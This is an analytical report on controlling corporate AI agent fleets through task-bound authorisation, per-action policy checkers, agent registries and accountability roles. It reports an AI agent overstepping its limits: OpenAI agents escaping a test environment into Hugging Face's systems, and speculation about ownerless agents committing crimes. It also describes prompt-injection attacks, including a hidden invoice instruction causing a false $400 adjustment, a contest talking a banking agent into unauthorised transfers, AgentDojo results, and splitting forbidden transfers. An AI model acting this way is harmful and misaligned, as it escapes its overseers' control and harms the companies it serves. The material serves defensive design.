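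For a company managing its own fleet, differences between servers matter less than whether the list of permissions is right. The first method is repeatable, but it starts from what the agent asked for, so the policy or Alice has to catch any permission the task doesn't require. That is still better than letting the agent collect permissions one at a time, because Alice sees them together and next to the task. But she may not know what "journal-entries.write" allows, so the server has to describe the permissions in terms people can understand. McGuinness offers no evidence on how often approvers catch an unnecessary permission.

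Some tasks also involve items that nobody can list beforehand. An agent reconciling a customer's account, for example, will not know which invoices it needs until it starts looking. For these tasks, McGuinness recommends limits that apply to every item, such as a single customer, a maximum amount or read-only access. This would work well for accounts, but he concedes elsewhere that missions are poorly suited to open-ended research and to assistants whose task emerges during a conversation.

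An agent can still act badly within a correct list. A hidden instruction in an invoice could cause Alice's agent to post a false adjustment of $400, and both the mission and the token would allow it. McGuinness accepts this, and for agents that take consequential actions he calls for a second layer that checks each action as it happens.

### Approvals in a large fleet

McGuinness recommends a separate mission for each task, so that a compromised agent can do less damage. Each mission would need its own approval. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents that each take on five tasks a day. At thirty seconds per approval, its staff would spend more than 400 hours a day approving missions, which is full-time work for about fifty people.

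If 10,000 employees have one agent each, the same work takes each of them two and a half minutes a day. The person who gives an agent a task is usually already at the keyboard, and one approval at the start may replace a dozen later prompts. The burden is much harder to spread when agents start tasks themselves, such as when an invoice arrives at night or another agent requests help.

People may also stop reading what they approve, as NIST observed of early agent projects. Bucci and colleagues warn that if a system asks for confirmation just as often when the stakes are low as when they are high, people will grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. With missions, the obvious shortcut is to approve "handle supplier invoices" for a whole year. McGuinness's draft advises against such standing missions but does not forbid them, and a company that used them widely would be back to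 something like a service account with a yearly review. Hardt's person server can approve some missions without asking anyone, which saves time but leaves the decision to whoever writes the server's rules.

Part of the fleet would not use missions. McGuinness writes that his design "adds cost without benefit" to credentials that one machine uses to access another as a service. He also excludes single requests and short authorisations that last only as long as the task. The nightly invoice script would therefore keep its service account. He presents these exclusions as sensible, and for the script they are, because its task never changes and no user approves each run.

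The boundary is less clear for long-lived agents. An agent that monitors a company's servers around the clock has no task that ends, and often no particular user. The confirmations that Microsoft's IT department asks of teams are closer to renewing a lease than to completing a mission. A company could give such an agent a new mission for each incident it investigates, but the monitoring would still need an ordinary account. The company would then have to maintain missions alongside its existing identity systems.

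McGuinness has also questioned whether OAuth is the right place for missions. In the last essay of his series *Mission-Bound OAuth*, he warns that the authorisation server would have to govern tasks, manage their life cycles and keep the ledger of missions, as well as issue tokens. He suggests a separate mission service that OAuth and other protocols could consult. This would keep the authorisation server simpler and let one mission cover agents that use different protocols, but the company would have another critical system to run and protect.

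### How far the drafts have got

McGuinness's draft is a first version, dated 6 July 2026, and lapses on 7 January 2027 unless he renews it. Hardt's protocol had reached revision 11 by 25 September and lapses on 29 March 2027. Hardt has changed it quickly, posting three revisions between 15 and 17 June. Both are individual proposals without formal standing at the IETF. The Foundation's threat model is an editor's draft that its members have not ratified.

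McGuinness and Hardt have influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had reached it independently. In his April draft, Hardt thanks McGuinness for his writing on agent authorisation. McGuinness had argued that AAuth seemed to need an object like a mission, and in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* he welcomes its addition to the main protocol.

There is little sign that anyone uses missions yet. McGuinness lists no implementations of his draft, and Hardt wrote in April that he knew of none for AAuth missions. A software directory's entry for Hardt's *AAuth* links to a demonstration and one "real world implementation". The entry describes that implementation as combining AAuth with signed web requests and does not mention missions. No company appears to have published results from running a fleet this way, such as how long approvals take, how often servers grant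 the wrong permissions or how many missions stay open after the work is done.

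## The case for deciding on each action as it is attempted

A mission would not have stopped Alice's agent from posting a false adjustment of $400, because none of its permissions required a source invoice. A third group would put a separate checker between the agent and the accounts. The agent submits each adjustment to the checker, which allows it to take effect only if it meets the company's rules. One of those rules could require a matching invoice.

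Oswal and Cadeddu argue that companies need such a checker because an agent's actions do not exist until the model composes them. A network rule can let the invoice agent reach the bank, but it does not determine which payments the agent may make. That depends on the amount and the recipient, which the model fills in only when it writes the request. The checker receives the completed request, so it can refuse a payment of 50,000 euros to an unknown supplier even if the agent's token is valid.

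Somebody still has to write the checker's rules in advance, so the argument does not make advance permissions useless. But checking each action as it is attempted lets the company apply those rules with more current information. When the invoice agent submits a payment, a checker could look up facts that the administrator who set the agent's permissions last month did not have: whether the goods have arrived, how much the agent has already paid that supplier today and whether anyone has withdrawn its authority.

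The checker also has to run outside the agent. Many teams write checks into the agent's own program. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest arrangement because the same people change the agent and its checks in the same release, under the same deadline.

Valente and Zalewski (2026), two members of Alphabet's security team, take a similar view in *Beyond Zero*. They describe a sales agent that tries to open a confidential planning document. Older controls allow this because the agent and its user both have valid credentials. Their proposed system would also consider that the user works only on financial services customers in one region. Fixed rules would set a minimum, and an AI system would judge riskier cases, with the option of asking for a manager's approval. The paper sets out a vision for Google and does not report test results.

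### Five questions about one action

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which sells a system of this kind. The system runs in a few private pilots, and they offer no data on outcomes. Their paper is useful for learning how a checker works and what it takes to build one, but not for estimating how much harm one prevents.

The design follows from five questions. Does the company know that the agent exists? Can the agent prove what it is? May it take this action? Can an outsider verify afterwards what happened? What is the agent made of, and has that changed?

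They argue that finding agents, verifying their identity, authorizing their actions, proving that the checks worked and detecting tampering are separate problems, and that solving one never solves another. Identity checks, decisions and records all begin when an agent makes a request, so an agent that never contacts the checker escapes all three, and the company has to look for it separately. Knowing that an invoice agent exists does not prove that the program now asking to pay is that agent. Proof of identity does not settle whether the payment is allowed. If a customer later asks whether the checker blocked a payment, the checker's own records are weak evidence. All of these controls can work correctly even when somebody has replaced the agent's model or software with a compromised version.

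The reasoning is sound within its scope, and Oswal and Cadeddu do not claim that the list is complete. Their own product does not cover the whole list. They have written code to search for unknown agents by comparing several sources, but nothing runs it yet. A separate tool that analyses agents' components is not connected to the checker.

### An email to an outside party

In the paper's worked example, a support agent tries to email a summary to someone outside the company. When the agent starts, a small companion program called a sidecar obtains a short-lived credential for it, using the kind of attestation that SPIRE performs.

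The model then decides to send the email and writes the recipient, subject and text. Before sending it, the agent submits the action to the checker over a connection secured with the agent's credential. The checker takes the agent's identity from the connection, because an agent could enter another agent's name in the request.

Next, the checker compares the action and its details with the company's rules. A rule might let support agents email only customers' registered addresses. The checker also looks up whether anyone has switched the agent off, then permits or refuses the email.

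A rule can only use details that reach the checker. It needs the address to judge the recipient and the text to look for confidential material, so a company that checks more must show the checker more of its correspondence. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that refusing by default does not protect against this added disclosure. An administrator who exposes one more field to the rules causes no refusal, so nothing signals the change.

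Finally, the checker adds its decision to a ledger. Each entry includes a hash that ties it to the entries before it, and the checker signs the entry with a key used only for that customer. The customer can export the entries and verify them with a tool that does not depend on Aurite's systems. Someone who controls both the database and the signing key could still rewrite the ledger and sign it again, and only a customer with an earlier export could detect the change.

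A ledger can also lose its newest entries and still pass verification, because the remaining entries are consistent with each other. Shaw (2026) showed this with a similar checker in *No Decision Without a Record*. Shaw set the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the ledgers lost seven decisions that the checker had already sent out, but every ledger passed verification. With the safer setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault.

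Even a complete ledger lists only decisions, so an entry that permits an email doesn't prove that the agent sent it. In those 70 runs, 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Shaw's client software would have stopped waiting.

### Refusing what nobody has defined

The checker refuses any action that no rule permits, including types of action that nobody has defined. Undefined types will be common because each company gives its agents different tools. Oswal and Cadeddu let each customer define its own types, because if the vendor shipped a fixed list, customers would have to wait for a new release whenever an agent needed to do something not on it.

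Suppose the invoice agent tries to issue a refund, an action the company has never defined. The checker refuses, and an administrator sees that an agent has attempted an action called "issue refund". The administrator can then define the action and write a rule for it, or leave it blocked. The company learns from the refusal that one of its agents attempts refunds, but refusals do not help it find agents that bypass the checker.

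The system keeps one row for each type of unknown action in each organisation and updates that row when the action recurs. A person who is refused usually reads the message and stops, but an agent may keep trying. If the table stored every attempt, a single agent making a hundred attempts a minute would add 144,000 rows a day and could eventually fill it.

The row contains the names of the action's fields but not their values. Nobody has yet decided which parts of a refund are confidential, so the table has no column that could hold a customer's name or bank details. An administrator can see that agents have tried to issue refunds, but not to whom or for how much. If the system fails to update the row, the refusal still stands.

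### What it costs to check everything

The first drawback is delay, because each action waits for a trip across the network, a decision and a write to the ledger. Oswal and Cadeddu give no figures, but others have measured the delay in similar systems of their own.

| System tested | Typical time per decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw's checker | 28 ms | One laptop, 20 decisions a second, ledger entry saved before the answer |
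| Open Agent Passport | 53 ms | Cloud service, without the network trip to reach it; log written after the answer |
| aiAuthZ | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | The gateway's own processing |
| FORGE | Under 1 ms | Up to 32 agents at once, customer-service tasks |

The second row comes from Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the third from *aiAuthZ* (2026) and the fourth from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026). According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), one session may involve dozens to hundreds of tool calls. At Shaw's speed, a hundred checks would add about three seconds, a small delay for an agent whose model takes seconds to produce each step.

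Capacity is a more serious limit for a large fleet. Shaw's checker has to add a customer's ledger entries one at a time, because each entry depends on the one before. It made about 58 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. If 10,000 agents each took one action a minute, they would need about 167 decisions a second. FORGE handled about 24,000 a second when Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded requests, so evaluating rules need not be the bottleneck. Shaw suggests splitting a customer's ledger into several chains, but has not tested this.

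Companies could save time by not checking minor actions, reusing earlier decisions or checking actions in batches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that each of these shortcuts leaves an opening for attackers. It proposes a quick check for actions already known to be safe and a full check for the rest, but nobody has settled how to sort actions reliably between the two.

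The second drawback is that every governed agent needs a sidecar, along with a registration entry and a change to how the company deploys it. Oswal and Cadeddu call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. The first governed agent also takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though later agents can reuse most of it.

The third drawback is that all governed agents stop when the checker fails. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this because a checker that let everything through during a failure would keep its guarantees only when nothing was wrong. In Shaw's tests, when the database crashed for 20 seconds, more than nine in ten of the requests sent in that time got no decision. Service usually returned within a second of the database restarting. This is a brief nuisance for a support agent, but a company that runs its payments, deliveries and customer service through one checker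 could lose all three at once. By default, Shaw's product instead lets actions through during a failure and logs them as unchecked.

A checker can also fail while the rest of the system keeps running. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their system checked nothing for fifty days while showing as ready. Its status was healthy because it had found no problems, but it had not looked for any. Operators can catch this kind of failure by occasionally giving the checker a known fault to find and seeing whether it raises the alarm. Shaw did something similar, weakening the database on purpose to confirm that the test could detect lost decisions.

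Oswal and Cadeddu accept that deciding on each action as it is attempted is not always worth these drawbacks. They recommend simpler checks inside the agent's own program if the agent has a short, fixed list of actions, deals with no outside parties and never has to satisfy an outside auditor. Many of the retrieval agents that Microsoft's staff build would probably meet these conditions.

### Prevented harm and wrong refusals

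Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the Open Agent Passport, reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under permissive rules, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. None of the 879 attempts under the strictest rules did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But those rules gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so they would have blocked legitimate transfers too. The contest shows that a checker can still block transfers after the model has been fooled, but not whether a bank could do business under such rules.

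Palumbo and colleagues, most of them at universities and none at Aurite, measured both how well checking each action stops harmful ones and how much useful work it still allows. Their system, FORGE, keeps a graph of which documents and messages may have influenced each action. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. The agent can still email an outsider a summary of a public document, which a ban on outside email would prevent.

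FORGE was tested on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With only a built-in defence that repeats the user's request, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter set of rules reduced successful attacks only slightly further, to 0.6%, and cut completed tasks by nearly half, to 33.2%.

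In a simulation of airline customer service with newer models, FORGE had the opposite effect, raising the share of tasks completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5%. The rules came from the airline's policy on matters such as cancellations. When FORGE refused an action, it returned an explanation, and the agent could try again. In a similar test for a retailer, the share rose by only about one percentage point.

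These results suggest that the damage from wrong refusals depends mainly on how well the rules fit the work. A checker can enforce an airline's rules about who may cancel a ticket because the airline has already written them down, but few companies have written down which documents may influence which emails. The tests ran on benchmarks, and none of these sources measures prevented harm or wrong refusals across a working company's fleet.

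### When every action is allowed but the task is over

Supporters of missions object that a checker can approve every step of a task that nobody wants any more. The finance agent that keeps reading confidential figures after the board has voted would pass each check, because its identity and permissions are still valid. McGuinness's *The Two Paths, in Brief* compares preparing a board presentation with and without a mission. Without one, an auditor finds three unrelated decisions in three systems: one for reading the figures, one for creating the document and one for notifying a reviewer.

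Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. Uchibeke concedes that the Open Agent Passport judges each action separately, so an agent could split a forbidden transfer into many small ones. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

A checker can take the task and its history into account when deciding on each action. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, would "authorize every action against the task and its accumulated state". In one example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers each night. Once it has read the ledgers, it can no longer contact the processor or outside support, but it can still post its summary to the finance team. It regains that access only under a newly authorised task. Silverlock admits that broad rules of this kind will also block harmless work.

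McGuinness also wants to combine the two approaches. In *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, he describes checkers that compare each action with the mission. If somebody closed the finance agent's mission at 2:00, such a checker could refuse the agent's next request without waiting up to five minutes for a token to expire. That answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to report that the board has voted. The checker would also depend on the mission server. If it refused every action whenever that server was down, an outage there would be a second way for the company's whole fleet to be stopped.

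How much to rely on missions and how much on runtime controls depends on the work. In *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough*, McGuinness would rely mainly on missions for a board presentation, where the systems and stages are known beforehand. For an agent that researches vendors and contacts the promising ones, he would rely mainly on runtime controls, including a check on every tool call and a person's approval before any message leaves the company.

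## Can every agent be registered?

A checker can refuse only the actions that agents submit to it, and a mission limits only the agent that has one, so neither helps with an agent the company does not know about. Vendors and advisers therefore tend to treat registration as the basis of all other control. Microsoft calls a single record of a company's agents "foundational to visibility, control, and trust". Gartner tells companies to build an inventory first and then set controls according to each agent's risk.

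The opposing view is that a registry ends up listing mainly the agents of employees who follow the rules. An employee who ignores the security policy will probably ignore the registration form too, so the registry is least complete where the risk is greatest. People who recommend registries accept part of this. Gartner expects employees to go around the company's controls when they cannot do their work in the approved tools. The Amazon Web Services blog post *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* gives slow central approval as a reason teams build agents without telling anyone.

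Who is right depends mostly on what an agent can do without being registered. If the payment system accepts only agents with their own credentials, and the company issues credentials only to registered agents, the invoice agent must be registered before it can pay anyone. Microsoft has shown that a registry can block unregistered agents in this way. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that an older registration interface would close on 15 June and that agents not re-registered by then would stop working.

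The gate does not work if Anna gives an agent her own password, one of the bad habits NIST described, because the agent then logs in as Anna, who needs no registry entry. A company can therefore hope to register every agent that has its own credentials, but not every agent that uses a person's.

### What an entry holds and when it appears

Microsoft says an agent made in its Copilot Studio gets a registry entry within seconds of being created. The entry contains the agent's name, description and identifier, its creator's email address, and the dates it was created and last changed. It also lists the agent's connectors, which are its links to other services, and shows whether the agent is enabled and which data protection policies apply. If the creator adds a connector, the entry changes and the platform checks the policies again. An administrator can block the agent, give it to somebody else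 or delete it from the screen that shows the entry.

This covers much of what a registry should record, and nobody has to fill in a form. But the creator's address only shows who built the agent, and someone else may be responsible for it now. The purpose is whatever description the creator typed, which could be as uninformative as "test 2". Microsoft's list of fields doesn't include an expiry date for the agent's authority.

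AWS made its Agent Registry generally available in August 2026. AWS (2026) describes it as a catalogue in which teams can find existing agents and tools before they build new ones. A developer can write a record by hand or supply a web address from which the registry fetches the details. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, an agent's record contains an agent card, a standard description of what the agent can do and how to communicate with it. Each record also needs a type and a name unique within the registry (AWS, *Comprehensive registry migration guide*). These fields are more useful to a colleague who wants to use an agent than to an auditor who wants to know who is responsible for it. A company can add an accountable owner to the record, for instance as a tag.

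A new record starts as a draft. The developer submits it, and a curator approves or rejects it. AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary*, a reference page for programmers, explains that other people can find a record in the catalogue only after approval.

The registry can also create records itself. A company can switch on automatic detection for all its AWS accounts, and the registry then looks for agents on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running them. The first search takes up to twenty minutes. After that, the registry adds a record when someone creates an agent and removes it when someone deletes the agent. For these agents, which already exist by the time a curator sees their records, approval determines whether colleagues can find them in the catalogue, not whether they may run.

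Automatic detection mislabels some programs as agents and misses some real agents. It gives every program it finds on the AgentCore runtime the type "agent" because, according to AWS, the service cannot distinguish an agent from a standalone server that only provides tools to agents. A person can correct the type later. The service detects only AgentCore runtimes and gateways, so it misses an agent on an ordinary rented server in the same account. The automatic record identifies an agent by its account number, region and resource number, not by the name its developers gave it, so a curator with several hundred of these records will have to ask around to find out what the agents do.

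Companies that use several cloud providers need a way to combine their lists of agents. Microsoft is previewing a feature that copies agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce and Databricks into its registry. Microsoft says an administrator has to start each update manually for now, but scheduled updates will follow. If the administrator updates the registry every Monday, an agent created on Google's platform on Tuesday and deleted on Thursday never enters it. Short-lived helper agents are even more likely to be missed.

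Microsoft and AWS both remove an agent's registry entry when somebody deletes the agent. This keeps the registry current, but an investigator who wants to know which agent changed a supplier's bank details last month may find no entry for it. Microsoft keeps the agent's activity data after deletion, and AWS records changes to the registry in a separate audit trail. A company has to make sure those records last long enough and that it can still connect them to a person.

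### Looking for unregistered agents

A company can look for unregistered agents by comparing the registry with other records that agents leave behind. Four kinds of record are particularly useful, and each misses different agents.

Searching the company's code for the software libraries that developers use to connect models to tools will find many agents before they run. It will also find abandoned experiments, and it will miss agents that office workers made without writing code. Deployment records show what is running on the company's own platforms, but not on a laptop. The identity system lists the credentials it has issued and when each was last used. This shows what a program can reach, but not whether a model is choosing its actions. Network logs show which machines contact the companies that provide AI models. A server that contacts one every few seconds at three in the morning is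 probably running an agent, but the logs may not show what the agent is for. They also miss an agent that runs entirely in a software vendor's cloud.

The next step is to match the records and investigate any mismatches. Matching is easiest if the same identifier appears in all of the records, which is one practical benefit of giving every agent its own identity. Without a shared identifier, somebody has to work out whether "invoice-agent-7" in the registry is the program that uses a credential called "fin-svc-prod".

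| What the company finds | What it could be | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A credential in use, but no registry entry | An unregistered agent, an ordinary script or a thief | What the credential can reach |
| Traffic to a model provider, but no registry entry | An unregistered agent or an employee using a chatbot | Which machine it comes from, and at what hours |
| Code for an agent, but no deployment | An abandoned experiment, or an agent running somewhere else | Whether its credentials still work |
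| A registry entry, but no traffic | A dormant agent, or traffic that the logs miss | When the agent last used its credential |

The first row deserves the most attention. If an unlisted program is using a credential that can make payments, the company should investigate the same day, but an unlisted agent that reads the canteen menu can wait. A company that investigates mismatches in the order it finds them may spend weeks on chatbots before it looks into a payment credential.

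Even one vendor's records may not match. A blueprint, Microsoft's template for a kind of agent, can exist in the identity system without appearing in the registry. Microsoft warns that blueprints customers created earlier may be missing from the registry, and that someone has to register them.

Agents on employees' computers are harder to find. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its security products would detect such agents on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw and later adding coding agents such as Claude Code. An administrator can see which devices run OpenClaw and can block the common ways of running it. The results go into an inventory that, according to Microsoft, also includes agents built on its own and other companies' clouds. These products should detect a well-known agent that an employee installs on a work laptop. They will be less effective at detecting a script that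 the employee wrote at home, and they will not detect agents on a personal computer that the company does not manage.

Products of this kind cover particular platforms, and there is little evidence about how much of a whole fleet they find.

### Estimating how many agents are on no list

AWS's blog post suggests a registration rate above 90% as one sign that a company's business units are ready to govern their own agents. It does not explain how to calculate the rate, which requires knowing how many agents exist, including those the company has never seen.

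Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

A company can treat two lists of agents as the two catches. Suppose the registry contains 8,000 agents and the network logs show 5,000, of which 3,200 are also in the registry. The registry therefore includes 3,200 / 5,000 = 64% of the agents in the logs. If it includes the same share of all the company's agents, then 8,000 is 64% of the total:

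total = 8,000 × 5,000 / 3,200 = 12,500

The two lists together contain 8,000 + 5,000 − 3,200 = 9,800 different agents. About 2,700 agents are therefore on neither list.

A company that divided its 8,000 registered agents by the 9,800 it knew about would report a registration rate of 82%, close to AWS's mark, but dividing by the estimated total gives only 64%.

With numbers this large, the standard formula gives a chance error of only about 200 either way. Mistakes in the lists can move the estimate much further. Suppose nobody noticed that 400 agents in the logs are in the registry under different names. The true overlap is then 3,600, the total falls to about 11,100, and the number on neither list drops from 2,700 to about 1,700. Registry entries for agents that no longer exist also push the estimate up, because those agents can never appear in the logs. The company also has to count the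 same thing in both lists. If forty copies of the invoice agent are running, the logs may show forty programs where the registry has one entry.

The method also assumes that unregistered agents are as likely to appear in the logs as registered ones, which is doubtful. If employees run another 4,000 agents on personal laptops at home, through their own accounts with a model provider, those agents are not in the registry and their traffic never crosses the company's network. The three counts stay the same, so the formula still gives 12,500, but the company now has 16,500 agents and a true registration rate of about 48%.

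The estimate would also be too low, though by less, if these agents occasionally appeared in one list or the other. When the same agents tend to be missing from both lists, the overlap is larger than it should be, and the registry looks more complete than it is. If instead the registry consists mainly of cloud agents and the logs mainly of laptop agents, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

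A company can reduce the problem by choosing lists that are likely to omit different agents. Expense claims for AI subscriptions, for example, might reveal some agents that the network logs miss. A thorough search of a few randomly chosen departments, including interviews with staff, is a better check. If investigators find 200 agents there and only 100 are in the registry, the registry covers about half the fleet, and the total is nearer 16,000 than 12,500. Staff may still hide some agents, so even this figure is better treated as a minimum.

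### What companies say about their own inventories

Surveys on this subject mostly measure managers' confidence. The most widely repeated figure comes from Gartner, which said in April 2026 that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for AI agents. This appears to be based on Gartner's (2025) survey of 360 people who manage business software at organisations with at least 250 employees, conducted in May and June 2025. Of those respondents, 13% "strongly agreed" that they had the right governance structures.

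The 13% excludes respondents who only somewhat agreed, and Gartner's announcement does not give their number. There could be many of them, since on another question in the same survey, 12% strongly agreed that agents would replace applications within two to four years and a further 34% somewhat agreed. The question behind the 13% also covered governance in general, so a company could have a complete registry and still answer no. The survey is now about a year and a half old, and most of the products did not exist then.

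Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* reports a later Gartner finding that 24% of organisations with a central strategy for generative AI think they have the right governance for agents, compared with 4% of those without one. The strategy may have helped, but a well-run company is also more likely to have both a strategy and good governance.

IBM's figure, that 18% have a current and complete inventory, bears more directly on whether every agent can be registered. Beam AI's *The Governance Gap*, a blog post from a company that sells agents, attributes it to a survey that IBM presented at its Think 2026 conference. Arslan's *AI Agent Sprawl Signs & Checklist to Manage Sprawl* repeats the number without giving the sample or the wording of the question. Both details matter, because a manager whose registry covers 95% of the fleet should answer no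 to having a complete inventory, as should a manager with no registry.

IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 regions from January to April 2026, and 70% said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track (IBM, 2026). The sample is much larger than Gartner's, and IBM published more detail about its survey, but the statement is about technology in general. The executives are also the people whom other teams bypass, and IBM sells software for managing agents.

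Executives surveyed for IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, an increase of 38%, which implies about 1,200 now. If few companies have a complete list of their agents, the current figure can include only those the executives know about.

Other surveys had similar results. Forkast cites one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 92% of security and IT chiefs at large companies lacked full visibility of their agents' identities. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on their decisions, live monitoring and audit trails. These results suggest that most large companies do not trust their own lists of agents, but none of the surveys measured how many agents are missing from those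 lists. To find out, researchers would have to compare the registries of a sample of companies with a search of their systems.

### Registration beyond the company

When the invoice agent writes to a supplier's sales agent, each company can search only its own systems. The supplier cannot tell whether invoice-agent-7 is in its customer's registry, or even whether the customer runs it. Some people therefore want registration that outsiders can check.

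*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful version of this argument. It proposes "identity binding", in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. If an agent made fraudulent phone calls, investigators could trace the calls to whoever controlled the agent. Customers might also be more willing to deal with an agent if they knew whom to sue, and a court would have evidence that the agent signed a contract on a particular company's behalf.

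A company's internal registry provides none of these benefits to outsiders. But Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers for agents are useful only if other parties recognise them. A company gains little from giving its agents public identifiers until its suppliers, banks and customers check them, whereas it benefits at once from being able to undo its agents' mistakes, whatever others do.

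Agents are harder to register than cars. A police officer can see that a car has no plate, but an unregistered agent may look to a website like any other visitor, and its owner can make a thousand copies in the time it takes to register one. Chan and colleagues mention a related danger, the Sybil attack, in which somebody creates many false identities to undermine a system such as an online vote. If anybody can add agents to a public registry without proving who they are, the number of entries is poor evidence of how many agents or people they represent.

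The Agent Name Service would let a company check who operates an agent and whether its software matches the registered version. It would build on the domain name system, which lets people reach a website by its name. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) argues that agents need an equivalent before they move money or share data. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard, now a Linux Foundation project.

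Sine gives the example of a company that uses an agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products, without the customer noticing. Sine writes that the service would reveal the change of ownership, but does not explain how the registry would learn of the sale. If the new owner has to report it, a dishonest one may hide the sale. The service seems more useful against a simpler fraud, in which a stranger's agent pretends to be an airline's booking system.

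Blycha, Myint and colleagues go considerably further in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). They propose registering agents as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified legal persons, such as a company. Each agent would also carry legal terms that software can evaluate whenever the agent acts. They argue that today's protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody validly gave it authority. They see a role for government in an independent registry, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents.

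That last idea would turn a public registry into a gate, much like an internal one. If banks refused unregistered agents, companies that wanted to pay through agents would have to register them. But the first bank to refuse them would turn away customers its competitors still accepted, so banks might wait for a law. No government appears to require companies to register all their agents. Blycha and colleagues' open questions include the legislative basis for their system and whether it works in empirical tests.

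### Privacy, cost and agents without owners

A registry of agents also records what people do with them. An employee might use a personal agent to prepare a complaint about a manager, and the agent's name and description could reveal this to every administrator with access to the registry. A public registry would raise the same problem for whole populations.

Chan and colleagues stress that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a purpose such as legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. This is a sensible design, but governments and thieves would both want the intermediary's database. An essay in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, accepts that tracing agents to people would require a unique identifier for every human user too. Its author wants to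 keep anonymous speech possible, including anonymous social media accounts, but rule out anonymous access to large amounts of computing power. That would protect a critic who posts under a false name, though much would depend on who decides which uses count as speech.

Inside a company, the main burden of registering every agent is the staff time needed to keep the registry accurate. If 10,000 agents each change once a month and a curator needs five minutes to review each change, the reviews take more than 800 hours a month, or about five full-time jobs. InfoQ (2026) reported that in the preview version of AWS's registry, any change to a record sent it back for approval. For automatically detected agents, AWS now keeps the approved version in the catalogue while a curator reviews the new one. A company can also approve every record automatically, but then nobody reviews them. As a compromise,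 AWS's blog post recommends automatic registration for personal assistants that cannot change shared systems, and review by a central council for agents that can affect other business units.

Registry software also changes. AWS launched the final version of its registry on 6 August and closed the preview on 17 September, which gave early customers six weeks to move their records and rewrite programs that used them. When Microsoft closed its older interface in June, customers who missed the notice risked having working agents stop. Administrative mistakes like this can do more damage when a registry is stricter about blocking unregistered agents.

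A central registry can also become a target. Microsoft's registry needs a stored access key to copy agents from Amazon Bedrock, and the permissions Microsoft lists for that key include running and deleting agents. Anyone who stole the key could do both. A company that only wants an inventory should ask whether the connection will work with read-only permission.

Finally, some agents may have nobody to register them. Inside a company these are orphaned agents, and an administrator who finds one can at least look for a new owner or switch it off. The essay in Hyperdimensional predicts that there will inevitably be agents that no person or company controls, which would rent their own computing power and pay for it by working or committing crimes. The OpenAI agents in the incident it starts from were less independent. They got out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company,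 Hugging Face, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could have shut them down.

The essay proposes giving ownerless agents permanent identifiers of their own, so that lawful ones could do business and criminal ones would lose access to the legitimate economy and to their money. It opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents because that would leave them with crime as their only income. The proposal conflicts with the plan of Blycha and colleagues, under which every registered agent has a legal person behind it. A criminal agent would also have little reason to keep its identifier if it could copy itself and register again. The essay considers blacklisting every ownerless agent that runs on the same model, which would make this harder but punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

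A company can manage its own fleet without settling whether every agent can be registered. An ownerless agent would come from outside the company, asking for data or offering to do work, and the company can refuse to deal with any agent that cannot name a person or company responsible for it.

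## Who answers for an agent, and how are idle agents found?

The invoice agent needs attention from several people. If its certificate stops renewing, an engineer has to repair it. If the company outsources its accounting, the head of accounts has to decide whether to keep the agent. If Alice gives it one supplier's invoices to reconcile, she has to judge whether the result is right. When a registry has only one "owner" field, nobody can tell which of these people it names.

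The difference matters when something goes wrong, such as when the agent pays an invoice that the company was disputing. The engineer can truthfully say that the software worked, and Alice can truthfully say that she never mentioned that invoice. The head of accounts, as the agent's accountable owner, decides whether it should keep paying invoices. The nightly script rarely raised this problem because it had one job that never changed, so the owner of the system could answer for everything the script did.

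### Microsoft's owners, sponsors and managers

In Microsoft's Entra, an agent's owner looks after its settings and credentials. Its sponsor, Microsoft's name for the accountable owner, decides whether the company still needs the agent and requests access for it. An agent can also have a manager, which gives it a place in the organisation chart.

| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | No | Yes, at least one | No |
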